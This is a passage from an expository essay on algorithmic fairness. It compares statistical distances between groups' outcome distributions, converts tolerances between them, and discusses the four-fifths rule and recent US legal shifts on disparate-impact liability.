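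For example, suppose half of S score 50 on a test and half score 70, half of T score 60 and half score 80, and d is the difference in scores divided by 100. The best pairing matches 50 with 60 and 70 with 80, so the earthmover distance is .10. Every rule that treats individuals fairly keeps the two groups' acceptance rates within 10 points of each other, and a lottery that accepts each person with a probability of score/100 produces a gap of exactly 10 points. A cut-off at 55 exceeds this limit by accepting half of S and all of T, but it breaks the condition on individuals because it gives people who scored 50 and 60 completely different chances although they are only .10 apart.

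If d can exceed 1, the inequality still holds but may be uninformative, since two groups could be 3 apart while acceptance rates never differ by more than 1. It also holds if we measure the difference between two people's chances by the maximum log-ratio instead of total variation, but Dwork and colleagues left open when it is exact in that case. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that when a score is itself the probability of acceptance, the theorem bounds the difference between the groups' mean scores, but not the gap in acceptance rates that appears if someone applies a cut-off to those scores. W1 between the outcome distributions averages this gap over cut-offs.

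The theorem also describes only the worst case, and a given rule may do better. A rule that gives everyone the same chance of each outcome is always fair to individuals, and it achieves parity however far apart the groups are. But if the groups are far apart, fairness to individuals permits large disparities. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Nine tenths of its members have low credit scores, compared with a tenth of everyone else. If people with low and high scores are 1 apart and people within each category are almost identical, the earthmover distance between the groups is about .80. A lender can then treat similar people alike by offering good terms to everyone with a high score and poor terms to everyone else. Only 10% of the minority would get the good terms, compared with 90% of the majority. The lender could even replace the poor terms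 with an advertisement designed to drive people away, and lose most of the minority while keeping most of the majority.

Dwork and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to require parity between groups and similar treatment only within each group. The other is to revise d so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, on the grounds that credit scores and test results don't measure potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

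## The same disparity under different distances

For a yes-or-no decision, the most common distances are all equal. Berkeley's six largest departments admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. If we code admission as 1 and rejection as 0, the total variation between men and women is .15. The Kolmogorov distance is the gap at the only cut-off between 0 and 1, which is also .15. To equalize the groups, 15% of one of them would have to move one unit, so W1 is .15 as well. The maximum log-ratio, however, is .41, because it depends on the ratio of 45 to 30 and not on the difference.

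With three or more outcomes, even the first three distances differ. The table gives the distance from R to each comparison group in the employer's ratings.

| Distance from R | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | .10 | .10 | .10 | .20 |
| Kolmogorov | .10 | .10 | .05 | .20 |
| W1, in bands | .25 | .40 | .10 | .20 |
| Maximum log-ratio | .69 | Infinite | .41 | .69 |

D is twice as far from R as A is in total variation, which counts the people the employer would have to re-rate to give a group the same distribution as R. But D is closer than A in W1, which counts the total bands those people would move. For D, the employer would have to re-rate 20 people in every hundred by one band each, a total of 20 bands. For A, it would have to re-rate only ten, but by two or three bands each, a total of 25 bands.

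Suppose one regulator allows a total variation of up to .15 and another allows a W1 of up to .22 bands. The first passes A, B and C and fails D. The second passes C and D and fails A and B, so they agree only about C. Changing the tolerances would not get them to agree on which of A and D to pass and which to fail, because A has the smaller total variation but D has the smaller W1.

B is farthest from R by both W1 and the maximum log-ratio, but only the log-ratio depends on B's top band being completely empty. If the employer moved one in every thousand members of B from band 1 to band 5, the log-ratio would drop from infinity to 4.6, and W1 only from .40 to .396.

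### Converting one tolerance into another

For scores between 0 and 1, the four distances always fall in the same order:

W1 ≤ Kolmogorov ≤ total variation ≤ 1 − exp(−maximum log-ratio).

The first step holds because W1 is the average gap over all cut-offs, and an average cannot exceed the largest gap, which is the Kolmogorov distance. The second holds because total variation is the largest gap over all sets of outcomes, including those defined by a cut-off. The third is the bound from Dwork and colleagues. If we place the five bands at 0, .25, .50, .75 and 1, the employer's figures are as follows.

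| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | .0625 | .10 | .025 | .05 |
| Kolmogorov | .10 | .10 | .05 | .20 |
| Total variation | .10 | .10 | .10 | .20 |
| 1 − exp(−maximum log-ratio) | .50 | 1 | .33 | .50 |

A limit of .05 on total variation therefore also keeps the Kolmogorov distance and W1 at or below .05. If the length of the outcome scale isn't 1, we must first divide W1 by that length, which is 4 for bands numbered 1 to 5.

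None of these inequalities holds in reverse in general. If everyone in one group scores .499 and everyone in the other scores .501, W1 is .002 but the Kolmogorov distance is 1. Moving the two scores closer together makes W1 as small as we like but leaves the Kolmogorov distance at 1, so a limit on W1 alone does not limit the gap at a cut-off. Similarly, a limit on the Kolmogorov distance does not limit total variation, because the two groups' scores can interleave, as in the earlier example where one group has odd test scores and the other has even ones. On a finer scale, the Kolmogorov distance between two such groups falls toward zero while total variation stays at 1. A limit on total variation also does not limit the log-ratio, which is infinite for group B.

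Partial reverses exist when we know more about the scores. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collected the known bounds among ten distances, and one of them applies to scales with a smallest step. A share of people equal to the total variation has to change outcome, and nobody who changes can move by less than the smallest step or by more than the whole range. Hence

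smallest step × total variation ≤ W1 ≤ range × total variation.

For the employer's bands, the step is 1 and the range is 4. C and D are at the lower limit, because everyone who has to move can move a single band, and B is at the upper limit. So a tolerance of .10 of a band on W1 guarantees a total variation of at most .10. On a fine scale, there is no such guarantee. When a model reports scores between 0 and 1 to three decimal places, the step is .001, and two groups can have a W1 of .001 and a total variation of 1.

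The range also limits how large W2 can be for a given W1. No move is longer than the range, so a squared move is at most the range times the move, which gives W2² ≤ range × W1. This is a special case of an inequality in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018). For scores between 0 and 1, if W1 is .01, then W2 is at most .10.

Another partial reverse applies when one group's scores do not bunch together. Suppose that in this group, any interval of scores of width w contains at most a share C × w of the people. Statisticians then say that the group has a density of at most C, and

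Kolmogorov ≤ √(2 × C × W1).

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) uses a bound of this kind to turn results about W1 into results about the Kolmogorov distance. To see why the bound holds, suppose that at some cut-off the other group's cumulative distribution function is higher than this group's by k. At higher cut-offs, the other group's function cannot fall, and this group's can rise by at most C per unit of score, so the gap takes at least k/C units of score to close. W1 is the area between the two functions, so it must be at least the area of a triangle with height k and base k/C, which is k²/(2C). If the other group's function is lower instead, the same argument works toward lower cut-offs.

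When one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1, and a W1 of .002 limits the gap at any cut-off to .063. If a model concentrates the scores so that the density reaches 10, the limit rises to .20. To guarantee a gap of at most .05 at every cut-off, W1 must be at most .00125 if C is 1 and at most .000125 if C is 10. For the groups at .499 and .501, the density is unbounded, so the bound places no limit on the gap.

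For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard conversion is Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(Kullback-Leibler divergence ÷ 2).

The inequality holds whichever group we write first, so we can use the smaller of the two divergences. For R and A that is .0352, which limits total variation to at most .13; the actual value is .10. A tolerance of .02 on the divergence guarantees a total variation of at most .10. When the divergence is above 2, the inequality is useless because it gives a limit above 1, and total variation never exceeds 1. A small total variation doesn't guarantee a small divergence, since R and B have a total variation of .10 but the divergence from R to B is infinite.

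Anyone who copies a tolerance from another paper should check how that paper defines the distance. Gibbs and Su note that some authors define total variation as twice the usual value. Han and colleagues use the whole area between two density curves, which ranges from 0 to 2, so a tolerance of .10 on their measure equals .05 on total variation as usually defined.

### What each tolerance guarantees about later decisions

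Suppose a firm keeps the distributions of two groups' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, within ε of each other. Someone else then applies the same rule to both groups' scores to select people. The table gives the largest gap in selection rates that can result.

| Distance within ε | Averaged over all cut-offs | Any single cut-off | Any one range of scores | Any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | ε | No limit | No limit | No limit |
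| Kolmogorov | ε | ε | 2ε | No limit |
| Total variation | ε | ε | ε | ε |
| Maximum log-ratio | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |

The last row is lower than the bound from Dwork and colleagues because the log-ratio limits the ratio of rejection rates as well as the ratio of selection rates. At a tolerance of log 2, for example, their bound is .50, but the largest possible gap is .33, which occurs when the selection rates are two thirds and one third.

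A lender who accepts everyone with a score of .5 or above rejects the whole group at .499 and accepts the whole group at .501. The lender could avoid this with a gradual rule, such as one where the chance of a loan rises steadily from 0 at a score of .45 to 1 at a score of .55. A difference of .002 in score then changes the chance by only .02. In general, if the chance rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate over a range of scores of width w, the gap in acceptance rates is at most W1 ÷ w. However, such a rule decides some applications at random, which few lenders would want to explain to a customer.

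Kolmogorov distance limits gaps in average benefits as well as gaps at single cut-offs. Suppose an employer pays a benefit that never falls as the rating rises. Any such benefit is a sum of steps, each paying a fixed amount to everyone above some cut-off. The gap between two groups' average benefits is therefore at most the Kolmogorov distance times the difference between the largest and smallest payments. With raises of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 percent, C's distance of .05 from R limits the gap in average raises to half a percentage point, and the actual gap is .3.

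The guarantee weakens when the rule selects a middle range of ratings or everything outside it. When the employer interviews bands 1 and 5, the gap between R and C is twice the Kolmogorov distance. Gibbs and Su explain that the factor of two arises because an interval is the difference between two cut-offs, and each can contribute a gap. The gap can exceed the Kolmogorov distance only if one group is ahead at one cut-off and behind at the other, as C is. A is never ahead of R, so no single range of ratings can produce a gap of more than .10 between them. A rule that selects many separate ranges can add up their gaps, and in the odd-and-even example it separates the groups completely.

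Only total variation and the maximum log-ratio cover every rule. The log-ratio also limits relative differences, so no rule can select people from C at more than 1.5 times the rate for R, or the reverse. But a stronger guarantee is harder to meet, and some of the rules it covers may never be used. If a firm will only ever apply a single cut-off to a score, a limit on total variation could force the firm to change its model to prevent disparities that its decisions would never produce.

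### Whose utilities count

Rychener and colleagues apply their utility reading of W1 to every integral probability metric. Each function in the family is the utility of some possible person, and a distance of at most ε means exactly that

| average of u in one group − average of u in the other | ≤ ε, for every utility u in the family.

Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is "no objective reason" to prefer the Kolmogorov distance to the others, and then choose among the distances by how easily a computer can optimize them.

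The equivalence is correct, and it makes the choice of family much easier to debate. But it restates the definition of the distance, so it cannot justify one family over another.

| Distance | Utilities in the family |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | Each extra unit is worth exactly 1 |
| Kolmogorov | All that matters is on which side of one cut-off the outcome falls |
| W1 | An extra unit changes utility by at most 1 |
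| Square root of the energy distance | The squared slope of the utility, added up over the scale, is at most 2 |
| Total variation | Any tastes, as long as the best and worst outcomes differ by at most 1 |

The last row differs slightly from Rychener and colleagues' list, in which utilities run from −1 to 1. That family of utilities produces twice the total variation.

This reading explains the reversal between A and D. One employee might value every step between bands equally, while another might care only about reaching band 3, because people below it lose their jobs. If both utilities run from 0 to 1, the first employee's expected loss from being in A instead of R is .0625, and from being in D it is .05. The second employee's expected losses are .10 in A and .20 in D. Total variation equals the largest expected loss anyone can have on this scale, so it puts D farther away. The W1 family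 instead allows utility to change by up to 1 between adjacent bands. The utility with equal steps can then run from 0 to 4, while the utility with a single step still runs from 0 to 1. The losses from equal steps become .25 in A and .20 in D, which are the W1 distances, so W1 puts A farther away.

Whether A or D is treated worse thus depends on how we compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Economists have long regarded such comparisons as difficult, and data about ratings cannot settle them. The answer also depends on how the ratings are used. D has much more to complain about if bands 1 and 2 lead to dismissal, but A does if the ratings lead to evenly spaced raises.

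On a continuous score, the W1 family excludes the utilities of people who face a cut-off. If a lender approves scores of .5 and above, a loan applicant's satisfaction jumps from 0 to 1 at .5, and no utility in the family can change that fast. This is why W1 is so small between the groups at .499 and .501, even though the lender would reject everyone in the first and approve everyone in the second. A limit on how much an extra dollar can matter seems reasonable when the number is itself the benefit, such as a salary, but the steps in the Kolmogorov family describe people's interests better when someone will turn a score into a yes or a no.

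Total variation has the opposite problem, because its family includes tastes that nobody has, such as a preference for odd test scores. W1's family also includes some strange tastes, such as wanting to move up from band 1 to band 2 but down from band 5 to band 4. The distance of .10 from R to C depends on that taste. If we keep only the people who prefer higher ratings, it falls to .05, while the distances of A, B and D don't change. If we then keep only those who also dislike risk, meaning that each extra band is worth no more to them than the one before, C's distance stays at .05. But none of them would rather be in C than in R, even though the two groups have the same average rating.

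When outcomes have no order, one outcome cannot be a unit more than another, so total variation is the natural choice. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares language models' answers to the World Values Survey with people's answers, using a Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation for the others.

However, the functions in the family can describe what an institution might do with the outcomes, as well as people's tastes. Perhaps no employee wants bands 1 and 5 to get special treatment, but an employer could well interview its best and worst performers together. It therefore seems best to base the family on people's plausible interests when the outcome is final, and on plausible later decisions when it is not.

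A rule can be unfair even if it gives equal utilities for everyone in the family. Rychener and colleagues give an example in which a firm sets salaries by predicted skill. For applicants aged 40 or under, skill equals their college grades. For older applicants, it equals work experience, which the firm cannot observe and is unrelated to their grades. The most accurate rule predicts each younger applicant's skill exactly and predicts ½ for every older applicant. If skill is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the two groups' predictions have equal means, but their distributions differ by .25 in W1, .50 in Kolmogorov distance and 1 in total variation.

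The best rule that satisfies exact parity uses grades for both groups. All the distances are then zero, and every possible person expects the same satisfaction in either group. But this rule makes an older applicant's salary depend on grades that are irrelevant to their work. Rychener and colleagues think it is fairer to treat all the older applicants alike than to run what amounts to a lottery among them.

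### How much the distances disagree on real data

Real distributions may never differ in these ways, so we need real data to see how often the choice of distance matters in practice. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) trained decision-tree models on US census records from California to predict whether people had a high income, had a job, commuted for more than 20 minutes, or still lived at the same address as a year before. For nine pairs of racial groups in each task, they reported several distances between the groups' predictions, averaged over 100 random samples. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes the same comparison.

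At a tolerance of .05, 12 of the 36 comparisons pass by the Kolmogorov distance and 18 by the Wasserstein distance (W1). (The heading of the Kolmogorov column mentions p-values, but the figures appear to be distances.) The six comparisons on which the two distances disagree all pass by W1 and fail by Kolmogorov, because W1 cannot exceed the Kolmogorov distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The only exception to this rule in the table is a Kolmogorov distance of .0144 beside a W1 of .145, where .0144 is presumably a misprint for .144.

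A looser tolerance for the Kolmogorov distance would not remove the disagreement, because the ratio between the two distances varies by task. For employment they are almost identical in every pair of groups, as we would expect if the comparison used the models' yes-or-no predictions. The Wasserstein distance is 42% to 81% of the Kolmogorov distance for income, 37% to 57% for commuting, and 35% to 55% for moving house. Between the groups that the census calls White and Mixed, the Kolmogorov distance is larger for moving house (.105) than for income (.082), but the Wasserstein distance is larger for income (.058) than for moving house (.044). These differences are several times the variation among samples.

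Within a single task, the two distances agree much better. Only one pair of the nine income comparisons swaps ranks, and by little more than the variation among samples. Someone who only wants to know which groups a given model treats most differently would therefore get much the same answer from either distance. The choice matters more for someone who needs a pass-or-fail result or compares different models.

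Han and colleagues compared different models in this way. Besides their penalty on the difference in means, they tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the first network's prediction, and the first is trained to prevent this. On the Adult census data, with race as the group attribute, the penalty cut W1 nearly in half, from .20 to .11, but barely changed total variation, which fell from .32 to .31. Adversarial training reduced W1 to .03 and total variation to .11, but it also lowered accuracy by more than five points.

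In eight comparisons, adversarial training had the lowest W1 every time but the lowest total variation only six times. In a larger census dataset, again with race as the attribute, its W1 was lower than the penalty's (.003 compared with .008), but its total variation was higher (.056 compared with .051). This last reversal is weak evidence, because the total variation after adversarial training differed widely between runs.

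Some reported disagreement between fairness measures may come from the way researchers measure it. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposed an index of this disagreement, where 0 means perfect agreement, and reported values from 0.99 to 1.14 for two face recognition models. The groups were people whose names began with different letters, and the index covered accuracy and two error rates but no distance between distributions. In the paper's example figures, all three measures rank the groups in the same order from best to worst. The index is still 0.91 for these figures, because a high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. Replacing accuracy with the share of mistakes lowers the index to 0.02.

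*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) gives a clearer case, although it compares two models instead of two groups. Both models predicted whether loan applicants in a German dataset were good credit risks, and they differed only in whether gender had a direct effect on the risk. Álvarez applied them to the same 300 applicants, once as if all were women and once as if all were men, and measured the distance between the two models' predictions. Averaged over the two settings, W2 was .039, total variation .428 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence .591. With a tolerance of .10, the models count as equivalent by W2 but different by the other two measures.

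Much of this conflict comes from applying one tolerance to three distances with different scales, and Álvarez acknowledges that each distance may need its own. But W2 also orders two of the results differently from the other two distances, and no choice of tolerances would change that. Álvarez repeated the calculation in a way that preserved more of the differences between individual applicants, which made the distributions wider. W2 for the all-women setting in this version was .050, about twice the .026 for the all-men setting in the original version. Total variation was smaller for the all-women setting, at .243 compared with .397, and so was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, at .063 compared with .272.

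The low values of W2 would give little reassurance to a lender with a fixed cut-off. Suppose the lender accepts everyone whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least .70. In the original calculation, the model with a direct effect of gender accepts 45 percentage points fewer people in the all-women setting than in the all-men setting, while the other model accepts about 10 points more. The two models' acceptance rates must therefore differ by at least 27 points in at least one of the two settings, even though W2 between the models is never above .052.

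Álvarez advises auditors to report all three distances because the verdict can depend on which one they use. This is good advice for an investigation, but a criterion has to produce a verdict, and a firm that can choose its distance after seeing the results will choose one under which it passes. A regulator should therefore name the deciding distance in advance and treat the others as supporting information.

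## Setting the size of the tolerance

A regulator that has chosen a distance must still set a tolerance, which has meaning only for that distance. In the employer's ratings, a tolerance of .10 passes A, B and C under total variation, only C under W1 measured in bands, and none under the maximum log-ratio. The best-known number comes from American employment law.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) contain a test for "adverse impact", in which we divide the selection rate of each racial, sex or ethnic group by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths, but not one above it, as evidence of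 adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim, in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, give the example of a tool that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, which is below four fifths.

The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged people of a particular race, sex or ethnic group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of minority or female applicants unlike the usual pool. The National Law Review calls the test a "rule of thumb" on which the EEOC often relies.

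A ratio below four fifths also doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, though it starts that argument, which a ratio of .81 usually doesn't. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows claims of disparate impact without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

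Raghavan and Kim observe that many developers trying to make their models fair use the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance. These developers treat a threshold for closer review as a pass mark. A model with a selection-rate ratio of .81 may still be unlawful, and one with a ratio of .79 may be lawful if it predicts job performance well.

The rule applies to a yes-or-no decision, so the employer with five bands must first say what the bands are for. If bands 4 and 5 earn a bonus, the rate is 30% for R, C and D, 25% for A and 20% for B. A passes with a ratio of .83 and B fails with .67, although both are .10 from R in total variation. If only band 5 earns a promotion, C has the highest rate, 15%, and R fails with a ratio of .67, because the rule compares each group with the most successful group, not with the majority.

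Agencies normally look at the result of a whole hiring process and examine its separate steps only in certain circumstances. This matters because the steps' ratios multiply. If a résumé screen, a test and an interview each select from one group at .90 times the other's rate, every step passes, but the process as a whole has a ratio of .73.

### What four fifths allows

If the most successful group has a selection rate of p, the four-fifths rule allows other groups to trail by up to .2 × p. That is 16 percentage points when the top rate is 80% and 1 point when it is 5%, so the rule is much stricter for scarce benefits, as defenders of ratios would want. But the allowance changes if we compare rejection rates instead and require the lowest to be at least four fifths of the highest.

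| Highest selection rate | Gap allowed, counting selections | Gap allowed, counting rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 points | 1.25 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 12.5 points |
| 20% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 5% | 1 point | 5 points |

The two versions are equally strict when the top selection rate is about 56%. When the top rate is 20% or less, an employer can reject everyone in another group and still pass the version for rejections, because a rejection rate of 80% or more is at least four fifths of 100%. Berkeley's campus-wide figures for 1973 fail the version for admissions, with a ratio of .78, but pass the version for rejections, with a ratio of about .85.

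In hiring, selection clearly means getting the job, but in layoffs it is less clear which outcome counts as selection. If an employer dismisses 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of the dismissal rates is .50, while the ratio of the shares who keep their jobs is .95. We can avoid the choice by applying the limit to every outcome, which amounts to a tolerance of log 1.25, or .22, on the maximum log-ratio. All four comparison groups in the running example would fail this demanding standard, since even C is .41 from R.

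### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give such claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In the order, which the Justice Department quotes, he objected that this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own regulations for programs that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has since given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

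The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, is the most direct challenge to the Guidelines. The opinion, from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. It does not discuss the four-fifths rule. It mainly objects to the study that the Guidelines require from an employer whose process has an adverse impact, to show that the process predicts or reflects job performance. The employer must supply 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office of Legal Counsel would require employers to show only a reasonable link to a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that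 an equally effective alternative exists. On this reading, a ratio below four fifths could still be evidence, but an employer would have far less to prove in response. The opinion does not address age discrimination.

The Guidelines were still in force when the opinion appeared, as the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged, and the online Code of Federal Regulations still carried the Labor Department's copy a week later. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. By October 20, 2026, it had sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would leave Title VII in place. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private claims and claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer therefore has less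 to fear from federal agencies than in 2024, but its applicants can still sue.

Comparable numbers are hard to find elsewhere. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, require employers to publish the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's rate, but set no minimum ratio. Under European Union directives, the test is whether a practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage", and courts decide how large the gap must be.

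### A share of the starting gap

Someone who doesn't know what gap is reasonable can ask for a relative improvement instead. Chzhen and Schreuder proposed a criterion of this kind for regression in 2022. It requires a predictor to have at most a fraction α of the unfairness of the most accurate predictor possible with the available information, so α = 1 requires no change and α = 0 requires exact parity. They measure unfairness with squared W2 distances, so α = .25 requires halving the distance itself, not cutting it by three quarters.

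The fraction has no units, so it is easy to apply to both salaries in dollars and sentences in months. But it depends on the choice of distance. For example, the penalty that Han and colleagues used to reduce racial gaps on the Adult data would meet a requirement to cut the gap by 40% under W1, but not under total variation, which barely changed.

An obvious objection to a relative target is that it rewards a bad starting point. If two lenders must each halve their gap in approval rates, one that starts at 30 points may stop at 15, while one that starts at 6 must reach 3. In the employer's ratings, A could stay .125 bands from R in W1, while C, which started only .10 away, would have to get down to .05. A firm could even deliberately create a bad baseline by training a first model with an input that widens the gap, such as zip code, recording the result, and then taking credit for removing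 the input.

Chzhen and Schreuder's version partly avoids this problem because its baseline is the best possible predictor, not the firm's own model. However, the firm still chooses the inputs and the quantity to predict, and either choice can enlarge the starting gap. Relative targets are easier to defend as a transitional measure. A lender with a gap of 30 points may have no way to reach 10 this year, and a limit it cannot meet gives it no reason to try. A regulator could set an absolute limit of 10 points and require the lender to cut its gap by one third a year until it reaches that limit. The gap would then fall from 30 points to 20, then to 13.3, and below the limit in the third year. The relative target would set only the pace, so a lender with a larger starting gap would have more time to reach the same limit.

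We can also compare a firm's gap with the gap it could have achieved by other means. This is close to the legal search for a less discriminatory alternative, which Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, connect to the mathematical problem of finding the fairest result any decision rule could produce at each level of performance. They consider yes-or-no decisions that depend on whether a person will succeed, such as whether they will repay a loan. The best rules are cut-offs on each person's probability of success, usually with a different cut-off for each group, however the developer builds the model. If a lender's gap is larger than it needs to be at the lender's own level of performance, the lender could reduce it without losing performance, and it is hard to see why any tolerance should allow it.

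This comparison has two limits as a way of setting epsilon. First, separate cut-offs by race are the kind of decision that the Office of Legal Counsel considers discriminatory, so an American employer may have no lawful way to adopt the best rule. Second, once a firm can reduce its gap only by giving up some performance, the calculation shows how much performance it would lose with each further reduction, but not whether the reduction justifies the loss.

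### Working back from the harm

We can make a tolerance concrete by calculating how much it could cost members of the group with smaller raises. Suppose everyone at the employer earns $60,000, and bands 1 to 5 bring raises of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 percent, as in earlier examples. The average raise is 2.6% in R and 2.05% in A, a difference of $330 per person in the first year. If A has 400 members, the group receives $132,000 less than it would with R's distribution. For B the difference is $600 per person. Both groups are within a tolerance of .10 on total variation, so an employer who adopts it accepts average losses of up to $600 per person.

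Suppose the employer decides it could defend an average difference of no more than $150, a quarter of a percentage point. It can convert this limit into a tolerance for each distance. Under total variation or the Kolmogorov distance, the gap in average raises is at most the distance times the ten-point range of raises, so the tolerance must be .025. For W1 in bands, the multiplier is seven points, the largest step between neighboring bands, so the tolerance is about .035.

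| Distance | Tolerance that limits the average difference to $150 | Comparison groups that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | .025 | None |
| Kolmogorov | .025 | None |
| W1, in bands | .035 | None |
| W1, in dollars of raise | $150 | D |

D loses only $120 per person on average, but it fails on three of the four distances. This is because the tolerances for those three have to be small enough to catch a shortfall between bands 4 and 5, where a step is worth seven points, while D's shortfall is between bands 2 and 3, where a step is worth one. If the harm has a natural unit, measuring the distance in that unit gives the employer the most freedom for the same protection.

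The answer also depends on how far ahead we look. If both groups kept the same distributions of ratings, and each year's rating were independent of the last, the gap of $330 between average salaries in R and A would grow to about $4,060 after ten raises. The number of applicants matters too, because a gap of two percentage points affects two people in a group of 100 and 20,000 in a group of a million. Each applicant's chance falls by the same amount, so an individual's complaint is no stronger against the larger institution, but the public has more reason to care about the larger total.

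Two groups can receive a decision at the same rate and still benefit unequally. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a medical treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms others through its side effects. Suppose treatment has a value of 10 for a patient with the disease and −2 for anyone else, and a hospital treats 30 of every 100 people in each of two groups. In one group 25 of the 30 have the disease, and in the other 15 do. The total benefit per 100 people is 240 in the first group and 120 in the second, although the gap in treatment rates is zero. When the effect of a decision varies this much from person to person, the tolerance should apply to the gap in average benefit.

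### Does a tolerance license disparity?

One side in the ethical dispute holds that a tolerance permits a wrong. A firm that may leave a gap of ten points has little reason to keep it to nine, and small gaps add up when they all favor the same group. Suppose A trails R by two points in each of ten yearly decisions. Each decision is within a tolerance of .05, but if the two groups had equal chances, A would trail in all ten only about once in a thousand times. A criterion could meet this objection by keeping the yearly limit and also setting a tighter one on the average gap over several years, with gaps in opposite directions canceling.

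The other side argues that strict limits can themselves cause unfairness. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group, and that employers who fear liability will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Burrows considers weak limits more dangerous, because automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable.

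*Ricci* shows that a limit can pressure an employer into throwing away a test. But the amount of pressure depends on what happens when the employer exceeds the limit. If the employer can keep the test by showing that it works, there is much less pressure to balance the results by race. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the Guidelines make this defense so expensive that employers would rather avoid the disparity. That objection is to the burden of proof, which a regulator could lighten without changing the tolerance.

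Theories of justice differ on whether the gap is the right thing to limit. Wilms and Heitz distinguish egalitarian views, which value equality itself, from several alternatives. John Rawls's maximin principle focuses on how the worst-off group fares, prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the disadvantaged, and sufficientarians ask whether every group reaches an adequate minimum. Suppose a lender can choose among these policies.

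| Policy | Approval rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 40% | .10 |
| Equalized | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Expanded | 60% | 42% | .18 |

If approval is good for everyone who gets it, an egalitarian who cares only about the gap picks the equalized policy. Someone with a maximin or prioritarian view picks the expanded one, and a sufficientarian who thinks 40% is enough would accept either the current or the expanded policy. A tolerance of .10 rules out the expanded policy, even though both groups do better under it than under either alternative. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous as an argument against valuing equality for its own sake.

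The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed, as it is for most jobs and university courses, because no policy can then raise both groups' rates. Falling behind is also harmful in itself in such competitions, since what an applicant can get depends on how others fare. For loans and medical treatment, where a decision-maker can often expand the total, it makes more sense to combine a fairly loose limit on the gap with a minimum for the worst-off group.

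### Two examples of exact parity

Whether exact parity is better than a tolerance also depends on why the groups differ. Rychener and colleagues construct a case in which exact parity makes predictions more accurate. Two groups are the same size, and half of each has a favorable feature. In both groups, 70% of people with the feature actually succeed, as do 30% of people without it. The training records show these true rates for the first group, but they are biased for the second, showing a 40% success rate with or without the feature. (Grades could be a biased record of intellectual potential in this way.) The model that best fits these records selects everyone in the first group who has the feature and nobody in the second.

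Exact parity forces the model to select half of the second group as well. Rychener and colleagues have the model select those with the feature, which gives the following shares of wrong predictions.

| | Error on the biased records | Error on true success |
|---|---|---|
| No parity requirement | .35 | .40 |
| Exact parity | .40 | .30 |

Anyone who checked the model against the records would conclude that parity had made it worse. A tolerance would undo some of parity's improvement in predicting true success. If the permitted gap were .10 and everyone selected from the second group still had the feature, the error on true success would be .32.

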